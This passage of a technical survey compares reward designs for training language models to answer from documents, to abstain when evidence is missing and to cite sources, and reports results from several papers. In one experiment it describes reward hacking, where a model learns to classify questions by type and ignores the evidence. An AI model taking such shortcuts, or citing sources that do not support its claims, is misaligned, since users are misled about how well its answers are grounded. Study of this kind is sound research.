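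When one kind of conflict falls behind on this measure, ReCon returns to recent questions of that kind on which all five answers failed. It selects one failed attempt based on the model's overall uncertainty and how close the attempt was to the true answer. (As printed, the formula for closeness favours the attempts furthest from the true answer, contrary to the description.) ReCon then generates new continuations from a point in that attempt where the model suddenly became less certain about its next word. A correct continuation gives GRPO a success to reinforce.

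The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap between the model's answer and the true one. RAMDocs is a separate test with other kinds of conflicting evidence. Trustworthy-Alignment trains models to follow documents, Knowledgeable-R1 trains them to use memory when documents are misleading, and KCR targets conflicts among documents.

| Training | ConflictBANK: among documents | ConflictBANK: with memory | RAMDocs: among documents | RAMDocs: with memory |
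|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 57.2 | 49.2 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment | 77.8 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 44.1 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 56.6 | 52.3 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 46.1 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 58.0 |

ReCon matched the best specialized method on conflicts among documents and did better than every specialized method on conflicts with memory. Extra sampling alone does not explain this. When Ma and colleagues applied the same procedure to both kinds of conflict without favouring the weaker one, the score for conflicts with memory was only 74.2. Training on one kind of conflict and then the other didn't work well either, because the model lost much of what it had learned first.

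The scores on questions where a document conflicts with the model's memory combine two opposite skills, rejecting a misleading document and accepting a correct one. On these questions, Ma and colleagues' version of Trustworthy-Alignment rewarded the model for giving the document's answer, even if that answer was false. That version scored 73.3, which suggests that the documents were correct for most of the test questions. The results therefore don't show how often ReCon's model kept a correct memory when every document was wrong.

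### EvidenceRL: separate rewards for evidence and correctness

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives one reward for agreement with the evidence and another for a correct answer. The paper applies this method to diagnosing heart disease from intensive care records and to answering multiple-choice questions from the US bar examination. In the medical task, the model lists five diagnoses and gives its reasoning for each.

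A small language model trained to recognize entailment reads the reasoning alongside each section of the patient's record. It estimates the probability that the section entails the reasoning and subtracts the probability that the section contradicts it. The result, g, lies between −1 and 1. If the sections disagree, EvidenceRL keeps the score furthest from zero. The total reward is

reward = format + correctness + 2 × (g + 1)/2

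Format is 1 if the response has the required structure. Correctness is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match the recorded ones. In the legal task, correctness is 1 for the right choice.

Because evidence has a weight of 2, an answer that follows a false passage can score higher than the true answer. An answer that follows the passage exactly gets 1 point for format, 0 for correctness and 2 for evidence, for a total of 3. If the passage completely contradicts the true answer, the true answer gets 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2. The model would therefore learn to follow the passage, as it would under CANOE. With equal weights, the two answers would tie. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable evidence.

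Keeping only the strongest score also leaves some contradictions unpenalized. If one section of the record gives a score of 0.9 and another gives −0.85, the reasoning receives 0.9. Reasoning that only restates the patient's symptoms could score well too, even if those symptoms don't justify the diagnosis.

Tamo and colleagues trained models with and without the evidence reward. In the table, the diagnosis score combines precision and recall for the top three diagnoses, and the evidence score is g averaged over all sections and multiplied by 100.

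| Model | Measure | Before training | Correctness and format | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Diagnosis | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Evidence | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Diagnosis | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Evidence | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Diagnosis | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Evidence | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Rewarding correctness alone also improved agreement with the evidence, since the records usually support the right diagnosis. Adding the evidence reward increased that agreement much further but lowered the diagnosis score by 3 to 5 points. Direct preference optimization on pairs chosen only for agreement with the evidence raised Llama's evidence score to 62.4, but its diagnosis score only to 38.7.

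On the bar examination, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error for 173 questions. The share of its correct answers with strong support from the evidence rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

The evidence scores come from the same kind of judge that provided the reward, so Tamo and colleagues repeated the medical evaluation with a different entailment model. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported still rose for all five models they trained, but by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 points under the original judge.

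## Rewarding abstention when the document lacks the answer: GRACE and paired contexts

CANOE's training documents always contained the answer, so the model never practised saying that the answer was missing. In a grounded task, a model should decide whether to abstain based on what the document contains, whereas TruthRL's reward bases that decision on the model's chance of being right.

Such a reward needs a definition of sufficient evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The catalogue entry that misprints the year of Kalai's dissertation is therefore sufficient for a question about that year. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took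 a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The reader may combine facts in the text but may not assume missing connections, so a text that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born.

### How GRACE builds its training cases

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) controlled whether the context had enough information to answer a question by choosing which passages the model saw. They trained on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. Both datasets mark the passages that support each answer and the key sentences within them.

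Five retrieval methods each picked five passages per question. One always returned the marked passages, one picked passages at random, and the other three used keywords or learned measures of similarity. The distracting passages therefore ranged from closely related to irrelevant.

For each retrieval method, the researchers randomly assigned half of the questions to be sufficient cases and half to be insufficient. In sufficient cases, they replaced the lowest-ranked passage with any marked passage that the search had missed. In insufficient cases, they replaced all the marked passages with distracting ones. The number of passages stayed the same, so the model could not use it as a clue.

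Each retrieval method had its own random split, so most questions appeared in both forms. If the five splits were independent, a question had a 1 in 16 chance of being on the same side of all five.

The labels depend only on the marked passages. If an unmarked passage also contains the answer, a model that finds it there is scored as wrong.

### The staged reward

The model must begin its response either by quoting the evidence for its answer, which marks the passages as sufficient, or by opening a section for recalling its own knowledge, which marks them as insufficient. It then gives an answer in both cases. The reward has three stages, and scoring stops at the first failure.

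| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong judgment of sufficiency | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence sufficient | 1.5 + R |

R is the content score, a weighted sum of how closely the quoted evidence matches the marked sentences and how closely the answer matches the stored answer. Both comparisons use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The F1 version is the harmonic mean of the fractions of the two texts that this sequence covers. If a model copies a 200-word passage to capture a 20-word key sentence, the sequence covers all of the key sentence but only a tenth of the quotation, so the F1 score is 0.18. This discourages copying long passages, which CANOE's proxy reward would accept.

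Suppose the model thinks the passages are sufficient with probability q, and expects a content score of R if they are. Beyond the 0.5 points for format, declaring them sufficient earns q(1 + R) on average, and declaring them insufficient earns 1 − q. The model should therefore declare sufficient evidence when

q(1 + R) > 1 − q, which rearranges to q > 1/(2 + R)

The threshold is one third if R is 1, and one half if the model's expected reward for its content is zero. The reward therefore favors claiming evidence, especially on questions where the expected reward for quoting and answering is high.

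GRACE trains with a variant of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes most of that bias toward declaring the evidence sufficient. All eight answers in a group respond to the same passages. If half of them declare sufficient evidence and R is 1, the rewards are 2.5 and 0.5 in a sufficient case, and 0.5 and 1.5 in an insufficient case. After normalization, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. The effective threshold is then one half, and the content score mainly ranks the answers that quote evidence.

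### Why an answer from memory is allowed but unscored

When the evidence is insufficient, GRACE prompts the model to recall relevant knowledge and give a best guess. The guess does not affect the reward, whether right or wrong, because Zhao and colleagues did not want the model to learn to rely on memory.

Scoring the guess would also distort the judgment of sufficiency. If a guess earned an expected M points, the threshold would become (1 + M)/(2 + R + M). With R at 1, it would rise from one third for a model whose guess had no chance of being right to one half for a model whose guess was sure to be right. The reward would then encourage two models to judge the same passages differently because of what each had memorized.

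The drawback is that the reward does not depend on the quality of the guess. In one published example, the trained Qwen3-4B found the passages insufficient and then recalled the right answer. In another, the trained Llama-3.1-8B lacked the knowledge and answered "unknown". Both responses earn 1.5 points, and a confident made-up answer would earn the same.

### Results on QASPER and HotpotQA

Each test question came with three retrieved passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when the marked evidence was present, and the percentage for which it reported a lack of evidence when the marked evidence was absent. When the evidence was absent, a correct guess without such a report counted as a failure. The untrained models saw three worked examples in the prompt, including one abstention.

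| Model | QASPER: correct with evidence | QASPER: reported lack of evidence | HotpotQA: correct with evidence | HotpotQA: reported lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 70.6 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.9 | 44.6 |

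The clearest gain is on QASPER, where both models became much better at detecting missing evidence. Qwen's gain on HotpotQA amounts to 11 of 204 questions, which could be chance in a single run. Llama initially abstained far too often on HotpotQA. Training made it answer readily, but it then failed to abstain on more than half of the questions with insufficient evidence.

Two methods with narrower rewards failed in opposite directions. Qwen trained with ARENA, whose reward does not allow for missing evidence, reported a lack of evidence in only 21% of the QASPER cases where evidence was missing. TrustAlign, from Song, Sim and colleagues' *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), uses direct preference optimization to teach grounded answers, citations and abstention. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen trained with TrustAlign reported a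 lack of evidence in 97% of the HotpotQA cases where evidence was missing, but answered only 11% of the answerable questions correctly.

The ablations on HotpotQA suggest that GRACE's design matters most for the quality of the quotations.

| Version of GRACE (Qwen3-4B) | Correct with evidence | Reported lack of evidence | Overlap with marked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.6 | 66.2 | 70.4 |
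| Marked passages alone or distractors alone | 91.2 | 59.8 | 45.4 |
| One retrieval method | 89.5 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| No passages inserted or removed | 92.2 | 67.2 | 62.6 |
| Equal weights for evidence and answer | 89.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Exact matches only | 92.6 | 62.8 | 21.8 |

Requiring exact matches almost ruined the quotations, because a quotation with one wrong word then receives no reward. The version that left the retrieved passages unaltered did slightly better than the full method at answering and abstaining, but not when the researchers tested with a retrieval model that wasn't used in training. In that test, overall accuracy was 83.6% for the full method and 80.6% for the unaltered version.

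Zhao and colleagues' results give little support to their further claim that GRACE carries over to a new dataset. Qwen trained on QASPER reached 78.0% overall accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 77.8% for the untrained model. When a reranker improved the retrieved passages, the trained model scored 83.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 85.0%. Scores on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, stayed the same or rose slightly, so training did no visible harm to general knowledge.

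### PFaithBench: one question, two contexts

GRACE's two kinds of case can differ in several passages at once. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, instead make the smallest change that removes the answer. In one example, a passage about private schooling traces compulsory education to "Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient version deletes only those words.

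Their benchmark, PFaithBench, contains 3,344 questions with both versions of the context. For questions that need several facts, the researchers swapped one supporting passage for an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model rewrote the passage, and two postgraduate students checked the rewrites and kept those that lacked the answer, a little over three quarters. Some of the passages state false facts, as CANOE's do.

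A model handles a pair correctly if it gives the right answer with the sufficient context and abstains with the insufficient one. The best of 39 open models, Qwen3.5-9B in its reasoning mode, did this for 64% of questions. By Zhang and colleagues' count, 35 of the 39 were more prone to answer without sufficient evidence than to abstain when they had it (the averages in their table give 34). Reasoning often made unsupported answers more common. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the insufficient cases without reasoning and 57% with it.

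### A reward for switching between answering and abstaining

Zhang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO and this reward:

| Response | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | 1 |

The reward penalizes a correct answer from memory as much as a made-up one when the document lacks the answer. If the document does contain the answer, even a wrong response receives a higher reward than an abstention.

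Let q again be the probability that the context is sufficient, and p the chance of answering correctly if it is. The expected reward is qp − (1 − q) for answering and (1 − q) − q for abstaining, so answering is better when q > 2/(3 + p). The threshold is 50% for a model certain to answer correctly from a sufficient context and 57% for one that would succeed half the time. Both thresholds are higher than GRACE's because of the penalty for answering without evidence. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses the same values for questions with missing information, except that answering such a question gets a reward of 0 instead of −1. That gives a threshold of 1/(2 + p), the same form as GRACE's.

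To test the value of pairing, the researchers also trained models on mismatched data, in which all the sufficient cases came from one kind of question and all insufficient cases from another. "Multi-hop" questions take several facts to answer, and "single-hop" questions take one. The table shows percentage error rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training data | Multi-hop: answered without evidence | Multi-hop: abstained despite evidence | Single-hop: answered without evidence | Single-hop: abstained despite evidence |
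|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

With mismatched data, the model learned to recognize the kind of question and largely ignored whether the context held the answer. This is a form of reward hacking that the training reward can't reveal, because the shortcut earns the maximum reward on the training data. With paired data, the share of pairs handled correctly rose from 30% to 61% on multi-hop questions and from 40% to 75% on single-hop ones. On passages from a source outside the training data, it rose from 45% to 76% for true passages and from 19% to 42% for false ones.

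The comparison doesn't show that each question must appear twice. Training would remove the same shortcut if both kinds of question appeared with documents that contain the answer and documents that lack it, even if no individual question appeared with both.

The proportion of sufficient cases matters as well. These figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are averages over the four parts of PFaithBench, in percent.

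| Sufficient cases in training | Answered without evidence | Abstained despite evidence | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| 75 | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues repeated this experiment with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer when the context was sufficient, the same as for abstaining. They describe the pattern as robust to this change, and a balanced mixture still worked well. But with 25% sufficient cases, the Llama model handled only 1% of pairs correctly on the true passages from the outside source, compared with 67% under the original reward. This is probably because wrong answers no longer earned more than abstentions, so the reward did little to keep the model attempting answers while it was still learning to read the contexts.

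### Whether to punish a correct answer from memory

One PFaithBench passage says that the singer Camila Cabello was born in Havana but omits a sentence about her native language. When asked what her native language is, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct inferred Spanish from her birthplace. The answer is true, but Zhang and colleagues' reward would give it −1 because the passage doesn't establish it.

Song, Sim and colleagues defend this kind of strictness. They count any answer that the documents don't support as a hallucination, because in their setting a reader must be able to trace every claim to a source. They point out that models that fill gaps from memory get better ordinary accuracy scores than models that keep to the documents. They concede that in many applications a model is expected to use its own knowledge.

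A lawyer checking what a contract says has little use for an answer that can't be traced to the contract, even if it is right, because the lawyer can't tell it from a wrong one. But when someone only wants to know which language Cabello grew up speaking, a model that abstains withholds a correct answer without any benefit to them.

How much the second user loses depends on how often such answers are right. In Zhang and colleagues' results, between 15% and 41% of the answers given without evidence matched the stored answer, depending on the model family. The share that was actually correct is somewhat higher, because the stored answer is deliberately false for a quarter of the questions. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions,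 and others combined partial information from the passages with information from the model's training. Joren and colleagues call abstaining solely because the context is insufficient "heavy-handed". They propose combining a sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer, which raised accuracy on answered questions by up to 10%.

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view and build training data that teaches a model to abstain only when both its memory and the passages lack the answer. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B could answer 18% of the test questions from memory when the passages lacked the answer, and strict grounding would forbid those answers. Training with their rule gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model an accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 58.9% when the passages alone determined when to abstain. This doesn't settle the dispute, because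 their scoring counts correct answers from memory as successes. When neither source contains the answer, they prefer "I don't know" even to a correct answer, arguing that rewarding a lucky guess encourages speculation.

GRACE's labelled best guess is meant to serve both users. The lawyer can ignore anything marked as lacking evidence, and the other user still gets an answer. But Zhang and colleagues instruct their judge not to count a concrete answer as an abstention, even if it follows a disclaimer. When the document lacks the answer, a labelled guess therefore earns the highest reward available under GRACE but the lowest under the paired reward.

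The compromise works only if the label is reliable. On HotpotQA, GRACE's Qwen model failed to label about 69 of the 204 insufficient cases, so roughly one in five of the answers it presented as backed by evidence lacked enough evidence. The label also doesn't show how likely the guess is to be right. Strict abstention avoids that problem because the model doesn't guess when it finds the evidence insufficient, but it can still fail to recognize such cases. The paired Llama model answered 14% to 18% of them.

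Abstaining may also do less for users' trust than hoped. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a user study, found that people may prefer an incorrect answer to an abstention, and that seeing a system decline some questions did not make them rate its other answers as more accurate. Training with a reward based on user preferences could therefore undo the abstention a model learns from either method.

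The two rewards do match their prompts. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to use only the supplied context, while GRACE prompts it to recall what it knows if the passages don't help. Neither study trained one model to follow both instructions. A system that can search can also look for the missing evidence before deciding whether to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents that may search repeatedly and still finish with "not enough information".

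## Rewarding citations: pointing to supplied passages and naming sources from memory

Most of the rewards described so far give a model no credit for showing its sources, although GRACE does score the evidence the model quotes. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, copy extracts from pages as references, and answer questions from them. People compared pairs of answers, using the references to check them without researching the question themselves, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The best system wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time. Choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. Against a model that had only imitated the demonstrators, the chosen answers won 68% of comparisons,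 and the model trained by reinforcement learning won 58%.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to follow each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software restricted quotations to exact text from the page, so the model could not invent them. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On a set of search-engine questions, 80% of answers passed both tests. When the system declined the third of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, 90% of the remaining answers passed. The researchers warned that a quotation can support a false claim, and that their models sometimes picked misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

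### A separate reward for each sentence and citation

A preference score covers a whole answer, so it does not identify which citation was bad. In February 2024, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced it with three automatic rewards. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, received a question and five retrieved passages and had to cite passages for each sentence. It first learned the format by imitating ChatGPT. The rewards then worked as follows:

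- Each question has a list of key facts. The answer gains 0.2 for each fact it contains and loses 0.2 for each one it omits.
- A sentence gains 0.2 if the passages it cites, read together, entail it. Otherwise it loses 0.2.
- A citation gains 0.2 if the sentence passes that test and the cited passage either entails the sentence alone or supplies something that the other cited passages lack. Otherwise it loses 0.2.

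Suppose a model has to answer who created Super Mario, and in which game and year the character first appeared. Passage A names Shigeru Miyamoto as the creator, and passage B names the game, Donkey Kong. The model writes three sentences.

| Sentence | Cites | Reward for the sentence | Reward for each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shigeru Miyamoto created Mario. | A | +0.2 | A: +0.2 |
| Mario first appeared in Donkey Kong. | A, B | +0.2 | A: −0.2, B: +0.2 |
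| The character was originally called Jumpman. | B | −0.2 | B: −0.2 |

The sentence rewards add up to 0.2 and the citation rewards to zero. The answer contains two of the three key facts, which adds another 0.2, for a total of 0.4. The last sentence is true, but it lowers the total by 0.4 because passage B doesn't mention the name.

Huang and colleagues used PPO, which can attach a reward to a particular place in the answer. They put each citation's reward on its closing bracket, each sentence's reward on its last token, and the reward for key facts at the end of the answer. PPO also passes some of each reward back to earlier tokens, but with their settings the reward's direct effect shrinks by 5% with each token further back. The penalty for the Jumpman sentence therefore falls mostly on that sentence.

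Because the rewards are summed rather than averaged, the model gains 0.4 for each extra sentence with one good citation, even if the sentence does not help answer the question. "I don't know" would lose 0.6 for the missing facts and 0.2 for an unsupported sentence, so an irrelevant sentence with a good citation would score higher than abstaining.

The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and ELI5, a set of Reddit requests for simple explanations. All figures are percentages. "Selected answers" means that the model trained on its own highest-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning.

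| Training | ASQA: key facts | ASQA: supported sentences | ASQA: useful citations | ELI5: key facts | ELI5: supported sentences | ELI5: useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward per answer | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
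| Selected answers, separate rewards | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Selected answers, then reinforcement learning | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Placing the rewards separately helped a little. As in the WebGPT experiments, selecting good answers helped more than reinforcement learning alone. The last version cited better than the ChatGPT model of the time, which supported 74.7% of its sentences on ASQA and 50.9% on ELI5.

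Better citations did not make the answers more accurate. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions the model had not trained on, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51% to 66%, while the share of true claims stayed at about 84%. The model wrote fewer sentences than before, so it did not pad its answers there either.

Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers from the final model and found 19 citation errors. In 12 of them, the model had misread the passage it cited. In another six, it cited irrelevant passages. For example, when asked about spin in quantum mechanics, the model described "spin up" and "spin down" states from memory and cited two passages that mentioned neither.

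### Finding the evidence in a long document

A model can easily read five short passages in full, but in a document of 50,000 tokens, it first has to find the relevant parts. A reward for the final answer does little to teach that. In *LONGRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) proved this for a simplified model and added a reward for finding the evidence.

The model receives each document divided into 64 chunks, lists the numbers of the chunks it considers relevant, then answers. One training question about the novel *The Last American* is why a people called the Mehrikans died out despite winning a naval war. The answer draws on four chunks, which cover the war's cause, its outcome, disease and changes in climate.

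In the proof, each chunk j has an adjustable score s_j, and raising the score makes the model more likely to list the chunk. Let p_j be the probability of listing it. The effect of a small change in s_j on the average reward is the covariance between the reward and listing the chunk. Since the model either lists the chunk or doesn't, this covariance equals

p_j(1 − p_j) × (average reward with chunk j listed − average reward without it)

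Suppose the answer is correct only if the model lists all four chunks, and it lists each one independently with probability 0.1. Listing one chunk then changes the outcome only if the model also lists the other three, which happens on average once in 1,000 attempts. The expression is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.00009. If each correct chunk also earns its own point, the expression increases by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.09. The added signal is 1,000 times as strong because it does not depend on listing the other three chunks.

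The same problem arises with GRPO. In this example, a group of eight answers would contain a complete list for only about one question in 1,250, and the model would learn nothing from the other questions.

The general proof allows for chunks of different importance, but its last step holds only if finding one chunk does not make finding the others more likely. A model that understands the question may well find related chunks together. The answer reward would then give a stronger signal than the published limit, though the signal would still be weak if complete lists are rare. The proof also assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the listed chunks. But the model can still see the whole document when it answers, so the list does not show which chunks it used.

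Rewarding only the share of needed chunks that the model finds would encourage it to list all 64. The researchers instead combined precision P, the share of listed chunks that are needed, with recall R, the share of needed chunks that are listed:

F = 5PR / (4P + R)

This score gives more weight to recall. A list of five chunks that includes three of the four needed ones has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, so F is 0.71. Listing all 64 chunks gives an F of only 0.25. With A as the reward for the answer, the total is

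reward = A + 0.1·F + 0.9·A·F

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the total reward with the list of five chunks is 1.71 for a correct answer and 0.07 for a wrong one. The small part of the citation reward that doesn't depend on the answer being correct gives the model some feedback before it can answer correctly. Abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is zero.

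A large Qwen model wrote the 46,000 training questions and marked the chunks needed to answer each one. If it missed a chunk that also contained the evidence, citing that chunk would count as an error in the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three long-document tests.

| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
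| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer reward only | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer and evidence | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Answer reward only | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Answer and evidence | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Answer reward only | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Answer and evidence | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

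The answer reward alone changed most scores by a few points and slightly lowered all three scores for the largest model. Adding the evidence reward improved every score. Both rewards were necessary. When Chen, Shieh and Bing trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the evidence reward alone, its accuracy on LongBench v2 rose quickly and later declined.

### References from memory

In a closed-book task, the model must cite from memory. A 2026 student project at Stanford University, Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, rewarded references that exist in bibliographic databases:

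reward = (valid − 2 × invalid) / total − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

If an answer has three real references and one invented reference, and half its sentences are uncited, it scores (3 − 2)/4 − 0.05 = 0.20. An answer without references scores −1.

A program looks up each reference in the databases CrossRef and OpenAlex and accepts it if the title, authors and year match a record closely enough. On 47 test references, it accepted no invented ones and rejected about 8% of the real ones.

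Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers each. The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 steps, then rose slightly with further training. Across the 160 answers, the number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while the total changed little. Results improved on 30 of the 40 questions. Goyal used these same questions to choose the best checkpoint, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model without this training, did better still, with 68.5% of its references invented.

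After training, the share of references with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, also fell from 54% to 14%. The program rejects a reference if its DOI belongs to a different paper, even if the cited paper is real. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from leaving out wrong DOIs rather than from recalling papers better.

Goyal gave answers with no references a score of −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing, but that penalty is too small. If a share v of the references is real, the first part of the reward is v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2, which exceeds −1 only when v is above one third. The model averaged −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so it would have scored higher by giving no references. It probably kept giving them because it rarely or never produced an answer without any.

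### A real reference may not support the claim

The Stanford reward does not depend on what the cited papers found. An answer in which every sentence cites a real but irrelevant paper gets the maximum reward of 1, even if the sentences are false.

Training made this kind of mismatch worse on at least one question, about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes. The untrained model cited a study titled "Effects of cannabidiol on liver enzymes in healthy volunteers". The trained model cited better-known papers about cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal attributes this to a drift toward famous papers, which are easier to recall and so more likely to pass the check.

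*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the citations that AI agents gave when answering biomedical research questions. Almost all the citations existed, but 15.9% of the 4,649 real ones did not support the claims attached to them. The paper argues that these errors are more serious than obvious fakes, because a reader who finds that the reference exists is more likely to trust it. The judge that assessed support read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some papers whose full text supports the claim.

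Studies of invented references may not be designed to detect citations of real works that don't support the claim. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge classifies each citation as real, fabricated or unverifiable. Its instructions let it use the surrounding text to identify the cited work, but not to assess whether the work supports the claim.

### Searching for the paper that an author cited

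A model that can search does not have to rely on its memory for references. In *ATTRICITE* (September 2026), Choi, Guo and colleagues hid the citation in a passage from a published computer science paper and trained Qwen3-4B to find the missing source. The model can take up to five actions, such as searching the Semantic Scholar database or reading a paper, and must finish by selecting one of the papers it found. It cannot invent a reference, because every option comes from the database. The reward is 1 for selecting the cited paper and 0 otherwise, so guessing never has a lower expected reward than giving up.

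They also tried adding 0.1 points whenever the right paper appeared in the search results. The table shows percentages for 299 passages published after those in the training set.

| Training | Right paper selected | Right paper found by search | Selected when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 58.6 | 84.2 |
| 350 passages, final choice only | 59.8 | 68.1 | 87.7 |
| 350 passages, with search bonus | 52.0 | 62.5 | 83.1 |
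| 1,000 passages, final choice only | 59.0 | 68.7 | 85.9 |
| 1,000 passages, with search bonus | 58.3 | 67.2 | 86.7 |

Most of the improvement came from better searches. For example, given a passage about how models decide to refuse a harmful request, the untrained model drifted into searches about cognitive psychology. The trained model kept the passage's distinctive phrase "single direction" in its search and found the paper. Training on computer science also raised accuracy on 143 biomedical passages from 43% to 54%. A much larger untrained model, Gemma 4 31B, still scored higher on the main test, at 72%.

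The search bonus did not help, whereas the evidence reward in LongRLVR produced large gains. One likely reason is that the search bonus was used on a task with only one paper to find, where the untrained model already succeeded about half the time. The final reward therefore gave the model many more successes to learn from than it would get on questions that need four separate chunks.

A citation that matches the author's choice may also fail to support the passage. Choi and colleagues checked 100 of the original citations and found that 68 directly supported the passage and five partly supported it. Another 20 gave background, six were only related to the subject, and one was unclear. For 15 of the passages, another paper could reasonably have been the source, but the model would get no reward for finding it.

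### Rewards that check both existence and support

Rewards for research agents, which search over many steps and then write a report with citations, can include both checks. *DR Tulu* (2025) stores every extract the agent retrieves under an identifier. The first part of its citation reward is the share of cited identifiers that match a stored extract. If a report cites four identifiers and one is invented, this part is 0.75. For the second part, a judge compares each claim with the extracts it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The judge also checks whether the extracts are relevant. A partly supported claim with relevant extracts gets the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 1, or about 0.67.

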